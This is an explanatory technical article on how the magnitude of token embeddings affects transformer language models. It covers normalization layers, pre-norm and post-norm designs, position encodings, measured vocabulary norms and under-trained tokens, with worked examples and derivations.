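# Sensitivity of transformer language models to the magnitude of input token embeddings

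## How a token's vector enters a transformer, and where its length can matter

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Almost every current one is a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer calculates with vectors (ordered lists of numbers), so the first step is to replace each piece of text, or token, with a vector called its embedding. A vector can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. Sensitivity to embedding magnitude is the degree to which a model's internal activations and output change when someone changes the arrow's length but not its direction. Length can matter even though transformers contain steps that discard it, because those steps act on copies of the vector and the original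 stays in the calculation.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a program separate from the network, splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *LLM Basics*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of "lighthouse", which a tokenizer can split into "light" and "house". Each token has an ID number that picks out one row of a table of learned numbers, called the embedding table, and this row is the token embedding. In small models of the GPT-2 era, the table has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers each. The lookup ignores context, so a token starts out with the same embedding wherever it occurs.

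The norm of a vector $x$ with $d$ entries is its Euclidean length, $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$, and its direction is $x/\|x\|$. For example, the vector (1, 5, 7) has norm $\sqrt{75} \approx 8.66$ and direction of about (0.12, 0.58, 0.81). Multiplying the vector by a scale factor of 2 doubles its norm to about 17.32 but does not change its direction.

### What the layers do with the vector

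After the lookup, the vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. Its learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the sublayer outputs the weighted sum of the values. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately. In the original transformer, it consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

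Each sublayer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The hidden state at a position is the value of this total after a given layer. They say a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" back to it, and whatever enters the sum persists unless a later layer cancels it. They leave normalization out of their equations on the grounds that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling, but that scaling is what matters for questions about length.

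The output matrix (also called the "unembedding") comes after the last layer and has one row per token. The dot product of the final vector with a row is that token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Some models reuse the embedding table as the output matrix, in which case the matrices are called "tied". Vaswani and colleagues tied them in 2017, and the Llama-style models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) still do. Other models learn two separate matrices, like those in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026).

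When the input and output matrices are tied, doubling a token's row in the stored table doubles the vector that enters the first layer, but also doubles the token's logit at every position, including in texts where the token never appears. To study the effect of the input vector's length alone, an experimenter has to rescale the vector after the lookup. When the matrices are separate, rescaling the row in the input table has the same effect as rescaling the vector after the lookup.

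A token's row in the embedding table can differ in length from the vector that the first layer receives. Vaswani and colleagues multiply every looked-up row by the square root of the model's width, a factor of about 22.6 at their width of 512. The modernized GPT-2 variant in *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplier. A model's vocabulary norm therefore means the typical norm of its token embeddings as they enter the first layer, after any such multiplication.

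### The step that discards length

Normalization layers rescale a vector to a standard size. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, take the mean and the standard deviation of the entries of a single vector, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. In the form that transformers use,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 .$$

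The layer applies the same learned gain vector $g$ and bias vector $b$ to every token, and $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the useful part was the rescaling and that the subtraction of the mean contributed little. Their RMSNorm drops it. With the same safety constant, and without the bias, it reads

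$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\|x\|^2+\epsilon}} .$$

In tests, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

Here is what both formulas do to (1, 5, 7) and to its double, with the gain at one and the bias and $\epsilon$ at zero:

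| Input | Root mean square | RMSNorm output | Mean | Standard deviation | LayerNorm output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 7) | 5 | (0.2, 1, 1.4) | 4.33 | 2.49 | (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07) |
| (2, 10, 14) | 10 | (0.2, 1, 1.4) | 8.67 | 4.99 | (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07) |

RMSNorm gives the same output for $x$ and $\alpha x$ for any positive scale factor $\alpha$, because the root mean square of $\alpha x$ is $\alpha$ times that of $x$, so the factor cancels in the division. LayerNorm's output is also unchanged, because the mean and standard deviation both scale by $\alpha$.

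The constant $\epsilon$ makes this cancellation slightly inexact, especially for short vectors. Suppose $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the example value in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), and an embedding has 4,096 entries and a norm of 1, which is close to the average in several recent models. The mean squared entry is then about 240 times $\epsilon$, and the RMSNorm output is 0.2 percent below its full size. If the embedding is a hundred times shorter, the mean squared entry is only a fortieth of $\epsilon$, and the output has about 15 percent of its full size. The mean squared entry equals $\epsilon$ at a norm of $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$, here 0.064. An experimenter can therefore lengthen a vector freely and the cancellation will still hold, but it fails if the vector is made too short.

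### Pre-norm, post-norm and the puzzle

How much of a vector's length survives depends on where the normalization stands. Write $h$ for the residual stream at one position and $F$ for a sublayer. (In attention, $F$ also depends on the other positions.) The two main designs are

$$\text{post-norm: } h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(h + F(h)), \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

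The 2017 transformer was post-norm. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that this made it hard to train because the gradients near the output are so large at the start that the learning rate has to begin close to zero and rise slowly. Without this warm-up, their model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of 8.45 on a German-to-English task, compared with about 34 with it. Pre-norm models could do without the warm-up, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard. Exceptions include OLMo 2, which applies RMSNorm after the attention and feed-forward sublayers, according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*.

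In a post-norm model, the first sublayer receives the raw vector. Doubling an embedding therefore doubles its query, key and value, which changes its attention scores. Normalization then resets the vector's length, so the only remaining effect is any change in direction that the first sublayer produced.

In a pre-norm transformer, by contrast, the first sublayer receives a normalized copy of the vector. This copy is the same for (1, 5, 7) and (2, 10, 14), so the sublayer computes the same output for both. The vector's length still matters when the sublayer adds that output to the raw vector. A reader commenting under *LLM Basics* concludes that the active parts of the network have access to the direction of the residual stream but never to its magnitude, which is correct as a description of what a sublayer receives. The reader gives the normalized length as 1, but before gain and bias it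 is $\sqrt{d}$ with either formula.

Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 5, 7) and the first sublayer outputs (3, 0, 0). Their sum is (4, 5, 7), which points 18.3 degrees away from the embedding. If the embedding is twice as long, adding the same output gives (5, 10, 14) and turns the direction by only 9.6 degrees. If the embedding is half as long, the direction turns by 32.5 degrees. The next sublayer normalizes these sums, but their directions still differ. The embedding's length therefore affects the normalized input to every sublayer except the first, through the ratio between the embedding and what the layers add to it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, prove a bound on how far a very long vector can turn in total.

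Pre-norm models do not renormalize the sum of the embedding and the layer outputs between layers, so hidden states can grow with depth, exponentially according to *Peri-LN* (2025), whereas post-norm keeps their size mostly constant. An embedding of ordinary length may therefore make up a small part of the total by the later layers. Pre-norm models also apply a final normalization just before the output matrix, as Xiong and colleagues describe, so a longer hidden state does not by itself produce more confident predictions. *LLM Basics* argues that a longer final vector makes the model more confident because it spreads the logits apart, which is correct for the vector that multiplies the output matrix, after the final normalization.

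### Position: added to the vector or applied inside attention

Attention alone does not account for word order, so a model needs another source of position information. The older method adds a position vector $p$ to the token embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sines and cosines. At width 512, each vector has 256 sine–cosine pairs, and each pair adds 1 to the squared norm, so every position vector has a norm of 16, whatever the token. GPT-2 and the text encoder of CLIP (a model that matches images with captions) add learned position vectors in the same way.

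Under this scheme, length already matters at the first normalization. Kim and colleagues write the input as $mv + p$, where $m$ and $v$ are the norm and direction of the token's embedding and $p$ is the position vector. As $m$ grows, $p$ stays the same size, so its contribution after normalization shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. To check this, they trained a small classifier to recover a token's absolute position from the output of the first normalization in a frozen text encoder. The classifier was always correct on ordinary inputs. When they multiplied one token's embedding by factors from 0.5 to 16, accuracy fell quickly once the embedding exceeded the encoder's natural scale.

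Rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021), adds nothing to the embedding. It acts inside attention, on the queries and keys. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score between positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

$$(R_m W_q x_m)^\top (R_n W_k x_n) = x_m^\top W_q^\top R_{n-m} W_k x_n ,$$

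which depends on position only through the distance $n-m$. A rotation leaves the norm of a vector unchanged. It also commutes with scaling, so a scale factor that did reach the query would multiply the whole score and could not drown out the position signal the way it drowns out an added $p$. In a pre-norm model the factor does not reach the first query anyway.

Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes how language models since GPT-2 have largely moved from added to rotary positions. Some now also leave position encoding out of certain layers. For example, a base model from November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* uses rotary encoding in its local layers, which attend to a limited window, and no position encoding in its global layers. The classifier experiment therefore does not carry over to most current language models. Kim and colleagues cite CLIP's encoder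 and Google's Gemma as examples of the pre-norm design, but only their argument about the residual sum applies to Gemma, because it uses rotary positions.

### Scaling one token, scaling all of them, and inserting a new vector

Experiments on length fall into three groups that are easy to run together, and they test different things.

If an experimenter scales only one token's vector in a pre-norm model with rotary positions, the first attention sublayer gives the same output at every position as before, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The first difference appears in the first layer's feed-forward sublayer, at the scaled token's own position. Other positions can be affected only from the second layer's attention onward.

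Scaling every token's embedding by $\alpha$ changes the balance between embeddings and sublayer outputs at every position. A normalization layer gives the same output for $h$ and $h/\alpha$, so one can divide the whole residual stream by $\alpha$ without changing what any sublayer receives. This restores the original embeddings but divides every sublayer output by $\alpha$. Doubling all embeddings in a trained model of this kind is thus equivalent to halving every sublayer's output. The effect of scaling depends greatly on whether it is introduced before or after training. The 2017 transformer used its factor of $\sqrt{512}$ from the first training step, so the other weights adapted to it. If a factor is introduced after training, the other weights still fit the old scale.

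In the third kind of experiment, the vector belongs to no token. It may come from gradient descent on a handful of pictures, as in the image-generation work of Kim and colleagues, from one of the model's own hidden states, or from an image. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors and an adapter maps these into the language model's embedding space, where they join the text embeddings in the input sequence. Such a vector has no row in the embedding table, so it has no normal length to restore, and it is often many times longer than a text embedding. Its direction may also be unlike those of the inputs the model was trained on. If the model handles the vector badly, either length or direction could be the cause, and comparing it with ordinary tokens does not show which. Norm matching rescales the inserted vector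 to the norm of the model's training inputs. This changes only the vector's length, so any improvement is due to length.

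## Measuring the norms a model normally receives

Norm matching needs a target, and judging whether a scale factor of 2 is drastic requires knowing how much token embedding norms already vary. Both require measuring the norms of the model's vocabulary embeddings. The average norm is close to 1 in most open-weight language models, but published averages range from about 0.4 to about 4, and a kind of token that has a large norm in one model can have a small norm in another.

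### Taking the measurement

Computing the norm of every row in the embedding table gives the norms a model normally receives only if the model doesn't multiply the rows after looking them up. The published code for Google's Gemma models, for example, multiplies each row by the square root of the model's width, as the 2017 transformer did. At a width of 2,048, this factor is about 45. An experimenter who inserts a vector after the multiplication but gives it the norm of a stored row makes it about 45 times too short, while one who writes a vector into the table with the norm of a first-layer input makes it about 45 times too long.

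A direct way to check for an embedding multiplier is to run a short text through the model, record the vectors that enter the first layer, and divide each vector's norm by the norm of its token's row in the embedding matrix. If the ratio is 1 for every token, there is no multiplier. Any other constant ratio is the multiplier. If the ratio varies from token to token, something else, such as an added position vector, changes the vectors between the lookup and the first layer.

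Some rows of the embedding table should be left out. Developers often pad the table to a rounder size (from 50,257 rows to 50,304, for example), and some entries are tokens that the tokenizer never produces. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, audited 291 open-weight model repositories and tested every row with a norm below $10^{-6}$. They decoded the row's ID into text, tokenized that text again, alone and inside eight phrases, and counted the row as reachable only if the same ID came back. Li and colleagues skip rows whose norm is practically zero. Leaving out empty rows hardly changes the average norm, since 47 of them in 50,304 lower it by about 0.1%, but a list of the tokens with the smallest norms is useless without such a filter.

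Write $e_t$ for the vector of token $t$ as it enters the first layer, $V$ for the number of rows and $f_t$ for the token's share of running text. The useful quantities are

$$\bar n = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \|e_t\|, \qquad \bar n_f = \sum_t f_t\,\|e_t\|, \qquad c = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t e_t, \qquad \|e_t - c\| .$$

The plain average $\bar n$ counts every token once, regardless of how rare it is. The weighted average $\bar n_f$ describes what the first layer receives when the model processes text, so it is the better target for norm matching. The two averages can differ noticeably. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the plain average is 0.80, but the comma has a norm of 1.10 and fragments such as "is" and "an" have norms of about 1.03. If tokens with a norm of 1.03 made up half of a text and the rest averaged 0.80, the weighted average would be 14 percent above the plain one. In GPT-2,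 the most common words have the smallest norms, so weighting should lower the average.

The last two quantities are the centroid and a token's distance from it. Scaling a token's embedding changes its norm by a known amount, but the effect on its distance from the centroid depends on the embedding's direction.

### Published averages

Li and colleagues measured most of the recent models in the table below. The figure for GPT-2 comes from *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023). The figure for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, comes from *Mapping the semantic void*, a forum post about its embeddings. None of these models scales its embedding rows after the lookup.

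| Model | Mean norm | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | about 0.4 | | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.69 | standard deviation 0.16 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | standard deviation 0.18 | Li and colleagues |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.80 | | Li and colleagues |
| Kimi-VL | 0.85 | | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 or 0.90 | standard deviation 0.18 | Li and colleagues |
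| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.08 | | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.09 | | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | | Li and colleagues |
| Ovis 2.5-9B | 1.38 | standard deviation 0.32 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-J | about 2 | nearly all from 1.74 to 2.24 | *Mapping the semantic void* |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3.96 | | Molina |

For Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues give two different averages without explaining the difference. Models with "VL" or "V" in their names, along with LLaVA and Ovis, also take images, but the table covers only their text embeddings. The November 2026 audit by Liu and colleagues is consistent with the pattern in newer models, where ordinary tokens have norms near 1.

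The spread of the norms matters as much as their average. Doubling an average embedding in Qwen2.5-7B gives a norm of 1.6, which is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and well beyond the longest token in the vocabulary, at 1.12. Scaling it by 1.2 gives 0.96, an ordinary norm for that model. In GPT-J, scaling an average token by 1.2 gives 2.4, which is above the top of the range. The same scale factor can therefore disturb different models by different amounts, so it helps to report both the factor and how many standard deviations the new norm is from the mean.

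Training can also push a token's embedding norm far outside the usual range. In Qwen2-VL, the image-reading version of Qwen2, the markers that open and close an image have the largest norms, at 2.46 and 2.33. The first is 11 standard deviations above the mean. The model's developers trained it with these markers, so an extreme norm is not harmful in itself if the other weights have adapted to it.

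### GPT-J's two shells

GPT-J has 50,257 token embeddings, each with 4,096 dimensions. Almost all their norms are close to 2, so the embeddings occupy a thin shell around the origin. Their centroid is farther from the origin than one might expect, at a distance of 1.718. Most embeddings are about 1 from the centroid, so they also lie in a second thin shell around it. *Mapping the semantic void* first presented the region where the two shells intersect as a peculiarity of the model, but later added a note, after comments from readers, that thin shells appear around any reference point in a high-dimensional space.

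The reason is that the random parts of many coordinates average out. Suppose each token is $e = c + z$, where $z$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Its squared distance from any reference point $r$ is

$$\|e-r\|^2 = \|c-r\|^2 + 2\,(c-r)\cdot z + \|z\|^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every token. The last has mean $d\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma^2$, so at $d = 4096$ it varies by only about 2 percent. The middle term has mean zero and standard deviation $2\sigma\|c-r\|$. If the typical distance from the centroid is 1, then $\sigma = 1/64$. The formula then gives distances of $1 \pm 0.011$ from the centroid and $\sqrt{1.718^2 + 1} \approx 1.99 \pm 0.015$ from the origin, where the measured value is about 2. The shell around the origin therefore follows from the shell around the centroid and the centroid's position.

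This argument does not explain why the centroid is so far from the origin. If 50,257 vectors of length 2 pointed in random directions, their mean would be about 0.009 from the origin. With the centroid at 1.718, three quarters of an average token's squared length comes from a component shared by the whole vocabulary. Two typical GPT-J tokens therefore have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 0.75, regardless of their meanings. Subtracting the centroid rotates a typical embedding by about 60 degrees. The shared component is smaller in GPT-2, where Molina's measurements imply a rotation of about 32 degrees.

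The random model is also wrong about the edges of the shell. Under that model, a token less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 from the centroid is practically impossible, because those limits are nine standard deviations from the mean. In GPT-J, about 500 tokens are more than 1.1 from the centroid, reaching 1.3, and about 1,000 are less than 0.9 from it, reaching 0.06.

### Which tokens are long and which are short

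Molina sorted the vocabulary of the smallest GPT-2 by embedding norm. The longest vectors belong to strings such as "SPONSORED", "soDeliveryDate" and "enegger", and the shortest to "at", "in", "on", "an" and "for". These lengths don't necessarily measure rarity. GPT-2 ties its input and output matrices, so the lengths also affect the logits, as does the last LayerNorm.

If $\hat h$ is the final hidden state after normalization but before the gain $g$ and bias $b$, the logit of a token with row $w$ is

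$$w\cdot(g\odot\hat h) + w\cdot b .$$

The second term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, regardless of context. When Molina multiplied the rows by the gain, the comma and the newline character moved to the short end, and the long end had no clear pattern. After the fixed term was added to each rescaled norm, "the", the comma, "and", "a" and "in" had the five highest totals, and uncommon bytes had the lowest. The word "in" had moved from second-shortest to the top five.

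These are the parameters of the *last* LayerNorm, so the reordering concerns GPT-2's output and doesn't show how its first layer treats a long or short input. It does suggest a reason for the pattern. The normalized final state has the same length in every context, so the length of a token's row limits how far its logit can rise and fall. "In" is fairly likely almost everywhere, and the fixed bonus can account for most of that probability. "soDeliveryDate" is likely only inside a particular kind of web page code, so its logit has to change a lot when such code appears. On this reading, length in an output matrix reflects how strongly a token depends on its context, which is close to information content and only loosely related to frequency.

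*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the output role shapes these lengths. It compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with public checkpoints. One version ties its input and output matrices, and the other keeps them separate. After 10,000 training steps, norms in the separate input matrix were about 0.8 to 1.0, hardly changed from their random starting values. In the separate output matrix, norms rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a text sample, then fell for the most common tokens. Norms in the tied matrix followed the same pattern. In another run with tied matrices, about 70 percent of the gradient norm reaching the shared matrix during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side.

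The comparison is limited because it uses one run per version, early in training, with training data that differs somewhat between versions. But it is enough to show that a norm–frequency curve from a tied model mostly reflects the embedding matrix's role in producing output. The first layer still receives embeddings with those norms.

The embedding norms in Qwen2.5-7B, which has separate input and output matrices, fit no general rule about common and rare tokens. The token with the largest norm is "áveis", a Portuguese word ending, and the comma is second. Most of the top ten tokens listed by Li and colleagues are very common pieces such as "is", "s", "an" and "on", although they describe the largest-norm tokens in such text-only models as typically rare fragments or syntactic markers.

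Interpreting the length of a token's embedding therefore requires knowing whether the model ties its input and output embedding matrices. According to Lopardo and colleagues, GPT-2, BERT and Gemma do, as do the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more do not.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some tokens are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but almost never appear in the training text. The best-known are the "glitch tokens" of the GPT-2 vocabulary, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", which GPT-3 models often failed to repeat on request. The embedding such a token ends up with depends on how the developers trained the model.

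With separate matrices, the input row of an absent token receives no gradient. The only thing that can change it is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With learning rate $\eta_s$ at step $s$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the norm after $T$ steps is

$$\|e^{(T)}\| = \|e^{(0)}\| \prod_{s=1}^{T} (1-\eta_s\lambda) .$$

Liu and colleagues checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data are public. They found 251 embedding rows with norms below $10^{-6}$, and none of the corresponding tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training text. Of the 251 norms, 250 lie between $3.23 \times 10^{-12}$ and $3.50 \times 10^{-12}$, about what the formula gives for a starting norm near 0.9 and the published training schedule. The embedding of every token that occurred in the sample has a norm between 0.11 and 0.60.

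Across the audit, 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output matrices had reachable tokens with input norms below $10^{-6}$, compared with none of the 101 tied models. Some of these tokens are ordinary text: Telugu word fragments in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1. Their norms are far below the level at which $\epsilon$ stops normalization from restoring a vector's size. Measuring only the output matrix would miss the problem. The output rows of these tokens mostly look normal because softmax sends a gradient to every output row at every step. In a sample of 979 such tokens, 92 percent had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the median.

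In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) use this difference to detect under-trained tokens automatically. For models with separate input and output matrices, they look for short input rows. For tied models, they compare each row's direction with those of tokens known to be untrained, since under-trained tokens point in similar directions in the output matrix. If the developers exempt the embeddings from weight decay, as the OLMo 2 team did, the input rows of tokens absent from the training data keep their starting length, so a search for short rows will not find them.

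In GPT-J, many glitch tokens have ordinary norms but lie unusually close to the centroid. *Mapping the semantic void* reports a consensus that they barely moved from their random starting points, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Two tokens within 0.06 of the centroid are at most 0.12 apart, whereas two independent random vectors of length 1 are about 1.4 apart. The starting vectors must have been tiny or already shared a large component, and something must have placed them all near the centroid, which is 1.718 from the origin.

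Inferring a model's training history from its embedding norms is therefore risky. The post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* treats a group of low-norm rows in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models as tokens that never occurred in training. A commenter objected that many factors affect norms, and that the inference requires separate input and output embedding matrices and weight decay on the embeddings. Absolute norms are also not comparable across models. The low-norm rows in GPT-oss have norms of about 2, which would be high in Qwen3-8B, while the largest norms in GPT-oss exceed 200.

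### The neighbours of "apple"

If an embedding's length reflects training settings and the requirements of the output matrix, its direction must carry most of the token's meaning. Kim and colleagues tested this in CLIP's text encoder by listing the tokens nearest to "apple". The nearest five by cosine similarity, which ignores length, are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". The nearest five by Euclidean distance are an invisible formatting character and the strings "altrin", "lestwe", "heartnews" and "samanthaprabhu". The two measures differ in the same way for "study" and "writing".

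Kim and colleagues explain the odd neighbours as tokens that merely have a similar length to "apple". The geometry points to a different explanation. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\cos\theta .$$

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently only because token vectors differ in length, and Euclidean distance favours short vectors. Suppose "apple" and a related word both have norm 0.4 and a cosine similarity of 0.4. The distance between them is 0.438. An unrelated token with norm 0.1, at a right angle to "apple", is only 0.412 away, so it ranks as closer. The strings in the Euclidean list look like rare social-media names and tags, so they may well be short, under-trained tokens. Printing their norms would show whether they are short.

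The lists compare stored vectors without running the encoder, so they don't show whether a longer vector for "apple" would change the encoder's output. They are relevant to a common step in such experiments, identifying an inserted vector by its nearest token. Cosine similarity is the safer measure for this step. In a model like GPT-J, where any two tokens already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, it is worth subtracting the centroid from both vectors first.

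## Working out what a longer or shorter vector should do

Even if direction carries most of a token's meaning, length can affect how a pre-norm model processes it. The first normalized copy of the vector for "apple" is the same at any length, but length changes the computation that follows. The architecture's equations predict that a much longer embedding will keep nearly the same direction through all the layers, so the rest of the text can hardly change it. They also predict that the first sublayer's output will largely replace a much shorter one. Some of these derivations are exact, and others depend on assumptions about the size of the layers' outputs that a particular model may not satisfy.

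In what follows, an experimenter multiplies one token's embedding by a scale factor $\alpha$ and leaves the weights and the other tokens alone.

### An added position vector fades

In models with added positions, the first normalization layer receives $mv + p$, the token's embedding (norm $m$, direction $v$) plus the position vector $p$. Dividing this whole input by $m$ does not change the normalized output, so

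$$\mathrm{Norm}(mv+p) = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(v + \frac{p}{m}\right).$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches $\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, which contains no position at all. To find the rate, Kim and colleagues expand the expression for small $p/m$. The part of $p$ that lies along $v$ only changes the vector's length, which normalization removes. If $p_\perp$ is the part at right angles to $v$, then for RMSNorm with a gain of one

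$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(mv+p) = \sqrt{d}\left(v + \frac{p_\perp}{m}\right) + \text{terms of order } \frac{1}{m^2}.$$

The normalized vector has length $\sqrt d$, so position makes up about $\|p_\perp\|/m$ of that length. The same argument works for LayerNorm after it subtracts the mean, unless the entries of $v$ are all equal, in which case the subtraction reduces $v$ to zero.

If $p$ is as long as the original embedding and perpendicular to it, the exact fraction is $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. This is 0.71 for the unscaled token and 0.45, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06 at scale factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The $1/m$ rule is accurate only at the larger scale factors. Going from 8 to 16 nearly halves the fraction, while going from 1 to 2 lowers it by little more than a third.

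The long token's first query, key and value come from this normalized vector, so they contain little information about the token's position. An attention head that normally finds the preceding word by its position vector should have trouble finding the long token. Other tokens keep their own position vectors, and the long token's attention output still includes their values. But that output does not restore the lost information, because it is added to a residual stream in which $mv$ is far longer than anything else. This effect does not occur in models with rotary positions.

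### A long vector turns little

The other effect of inflation applies to rotary models too. Suppose a sublayer adds an update of norm $C$ to a hidden state $h$, at an angle $\phi$ to it. The update has a component $C\cos\phi$ along $h$, which changes only the length, and a component $C\sin\phi$ across it, which turns it. The new hidden state therefore makes an angle $\theta$ with the old one, where

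$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\|h\| + C\cos\phi}.$$

Li and colleagues use this formula to compare image tokens with text tokens. With $C = 1$ and $\phi = 90°$, a hidden state of norm 1 turns by 45 degrees, one of norm 10 by 5.7 degrees and one of norm 100 by 0.57 degrees. Once $h$ is much longer than the update, multiplying its length by ten divides the turn by ten.

The angle $\phi$ matters mainly for short vectors. If $h$ and the update both have norm 1, the update turns $h$ by 30 degrees at $\phi = 60°$ but by 60 degrees at $\phi = 120°$, because an update that points partly backwards also shortens $h$. If $h$ has norm 10 instead, the same two angles give turns of 4.7 and 5.2 degrees. A right angle is a reasonable starting assumption for the first layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each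 layer's output and the hidden state it is added to in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The similarity was near zero in the first layer. After a short positive stretch, it was mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it turned positive.

In a rotary model, an experimenter can predict the turn at the first attention sublayer exactly, because that sublayer's output $F_1$ does not depend on $\alpha$, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. One ordinary run gives the embedding $e$ and $F_1$, and the experimenter can then compute the new direction for any scale factor from $\alpha e + F_1$. From the first feed-forward sublayer onward, the normalized input changes with $\alpha$, so $C$ and $\phi$ can change too.

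When Li and colleagues apply the formula to whole layers, they assume that $C$ and $\phi$ are the same for every token in a layer. Normalization partly supports this assumption, because a sublayer that receives only normalized vectors cannot produce a larger update for a longer vector. It can still produce a larger update for a vector that points in a different direction. Li and colleagues found that the assumption seems to fail in the image-reading model Ovis 2.5, whose image vectors have an average norm of 64, compared with 1.38 for its text embeddings. An update of size 1 at right angles to the vector would turn an image vector of average norm by 0.9 degrees and a text vector by 36 degrees. But the hidden states of image and text tokens changed direction from layer to layer at nearly the same rate.

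They suggest that the slowdown may be prevented by how the model turns images into tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary. That cannot be the whole mechanism, because the residual stream adds updates to a vector in the same way wherever the vector came from. If the image vectors are still long when they reach a given layer, they can turn as fast as text only if the layer produces larger updates for them, or updates closer to a right angle with them. Training can produce such updates because image vectors have their own directions and were long from the start. If an experimenter lengthens an ordinary token's vector after training, its direction stays the same, so the first layer's attention cannot compensate.

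### A bound over the whole depth

Kim and colleagues avoid the assumption of equal updates by working with the largest update that each sublayer could possibly produce. Let $B_\ell$ be the greatest norm that the output of sublayer $\ell$ can have for any normalized input. It is finite because normalized vectors lie in a bounded region and the sublayer is a continuous function of them. Let $S$ be the sum of all the $B_\ell$. If the initial vector $x^{(0)}$ is longer than $S$, the angle between it and the final hidden state $x^{(L)}$ satisfies

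$$\angle\big(x^{(0)}, x^{(L)}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{2}\,\frac{S}{\|x^{(0)}\| - S} \quad\text{(in radians)}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. An update no longer than $B_\ell$ can turn a longer vector $x$ by at most $\arcsin(B_\ell/\|x\|)$, which is never more than $\tfrac{\pi}{2}B_\ell/\|x\|$.
2. Each update can shorten the vector by at most $B_\ell$, so its norm never falls below $\|x^{(0)}\| - S$.
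3. The angle between the start and the end is at most the sum of the individual turns. Replacing every norm in that sum by the smallest possible one gives the bound.

With $S = 50$, an initial norm of 500 gives a bound of 10 degrees, and a norm of 5,000 gives about 0.9 degrees. The bound goes to zero as the scale factor on the initial vector grows. Kim and colleagues call this directional freezing.

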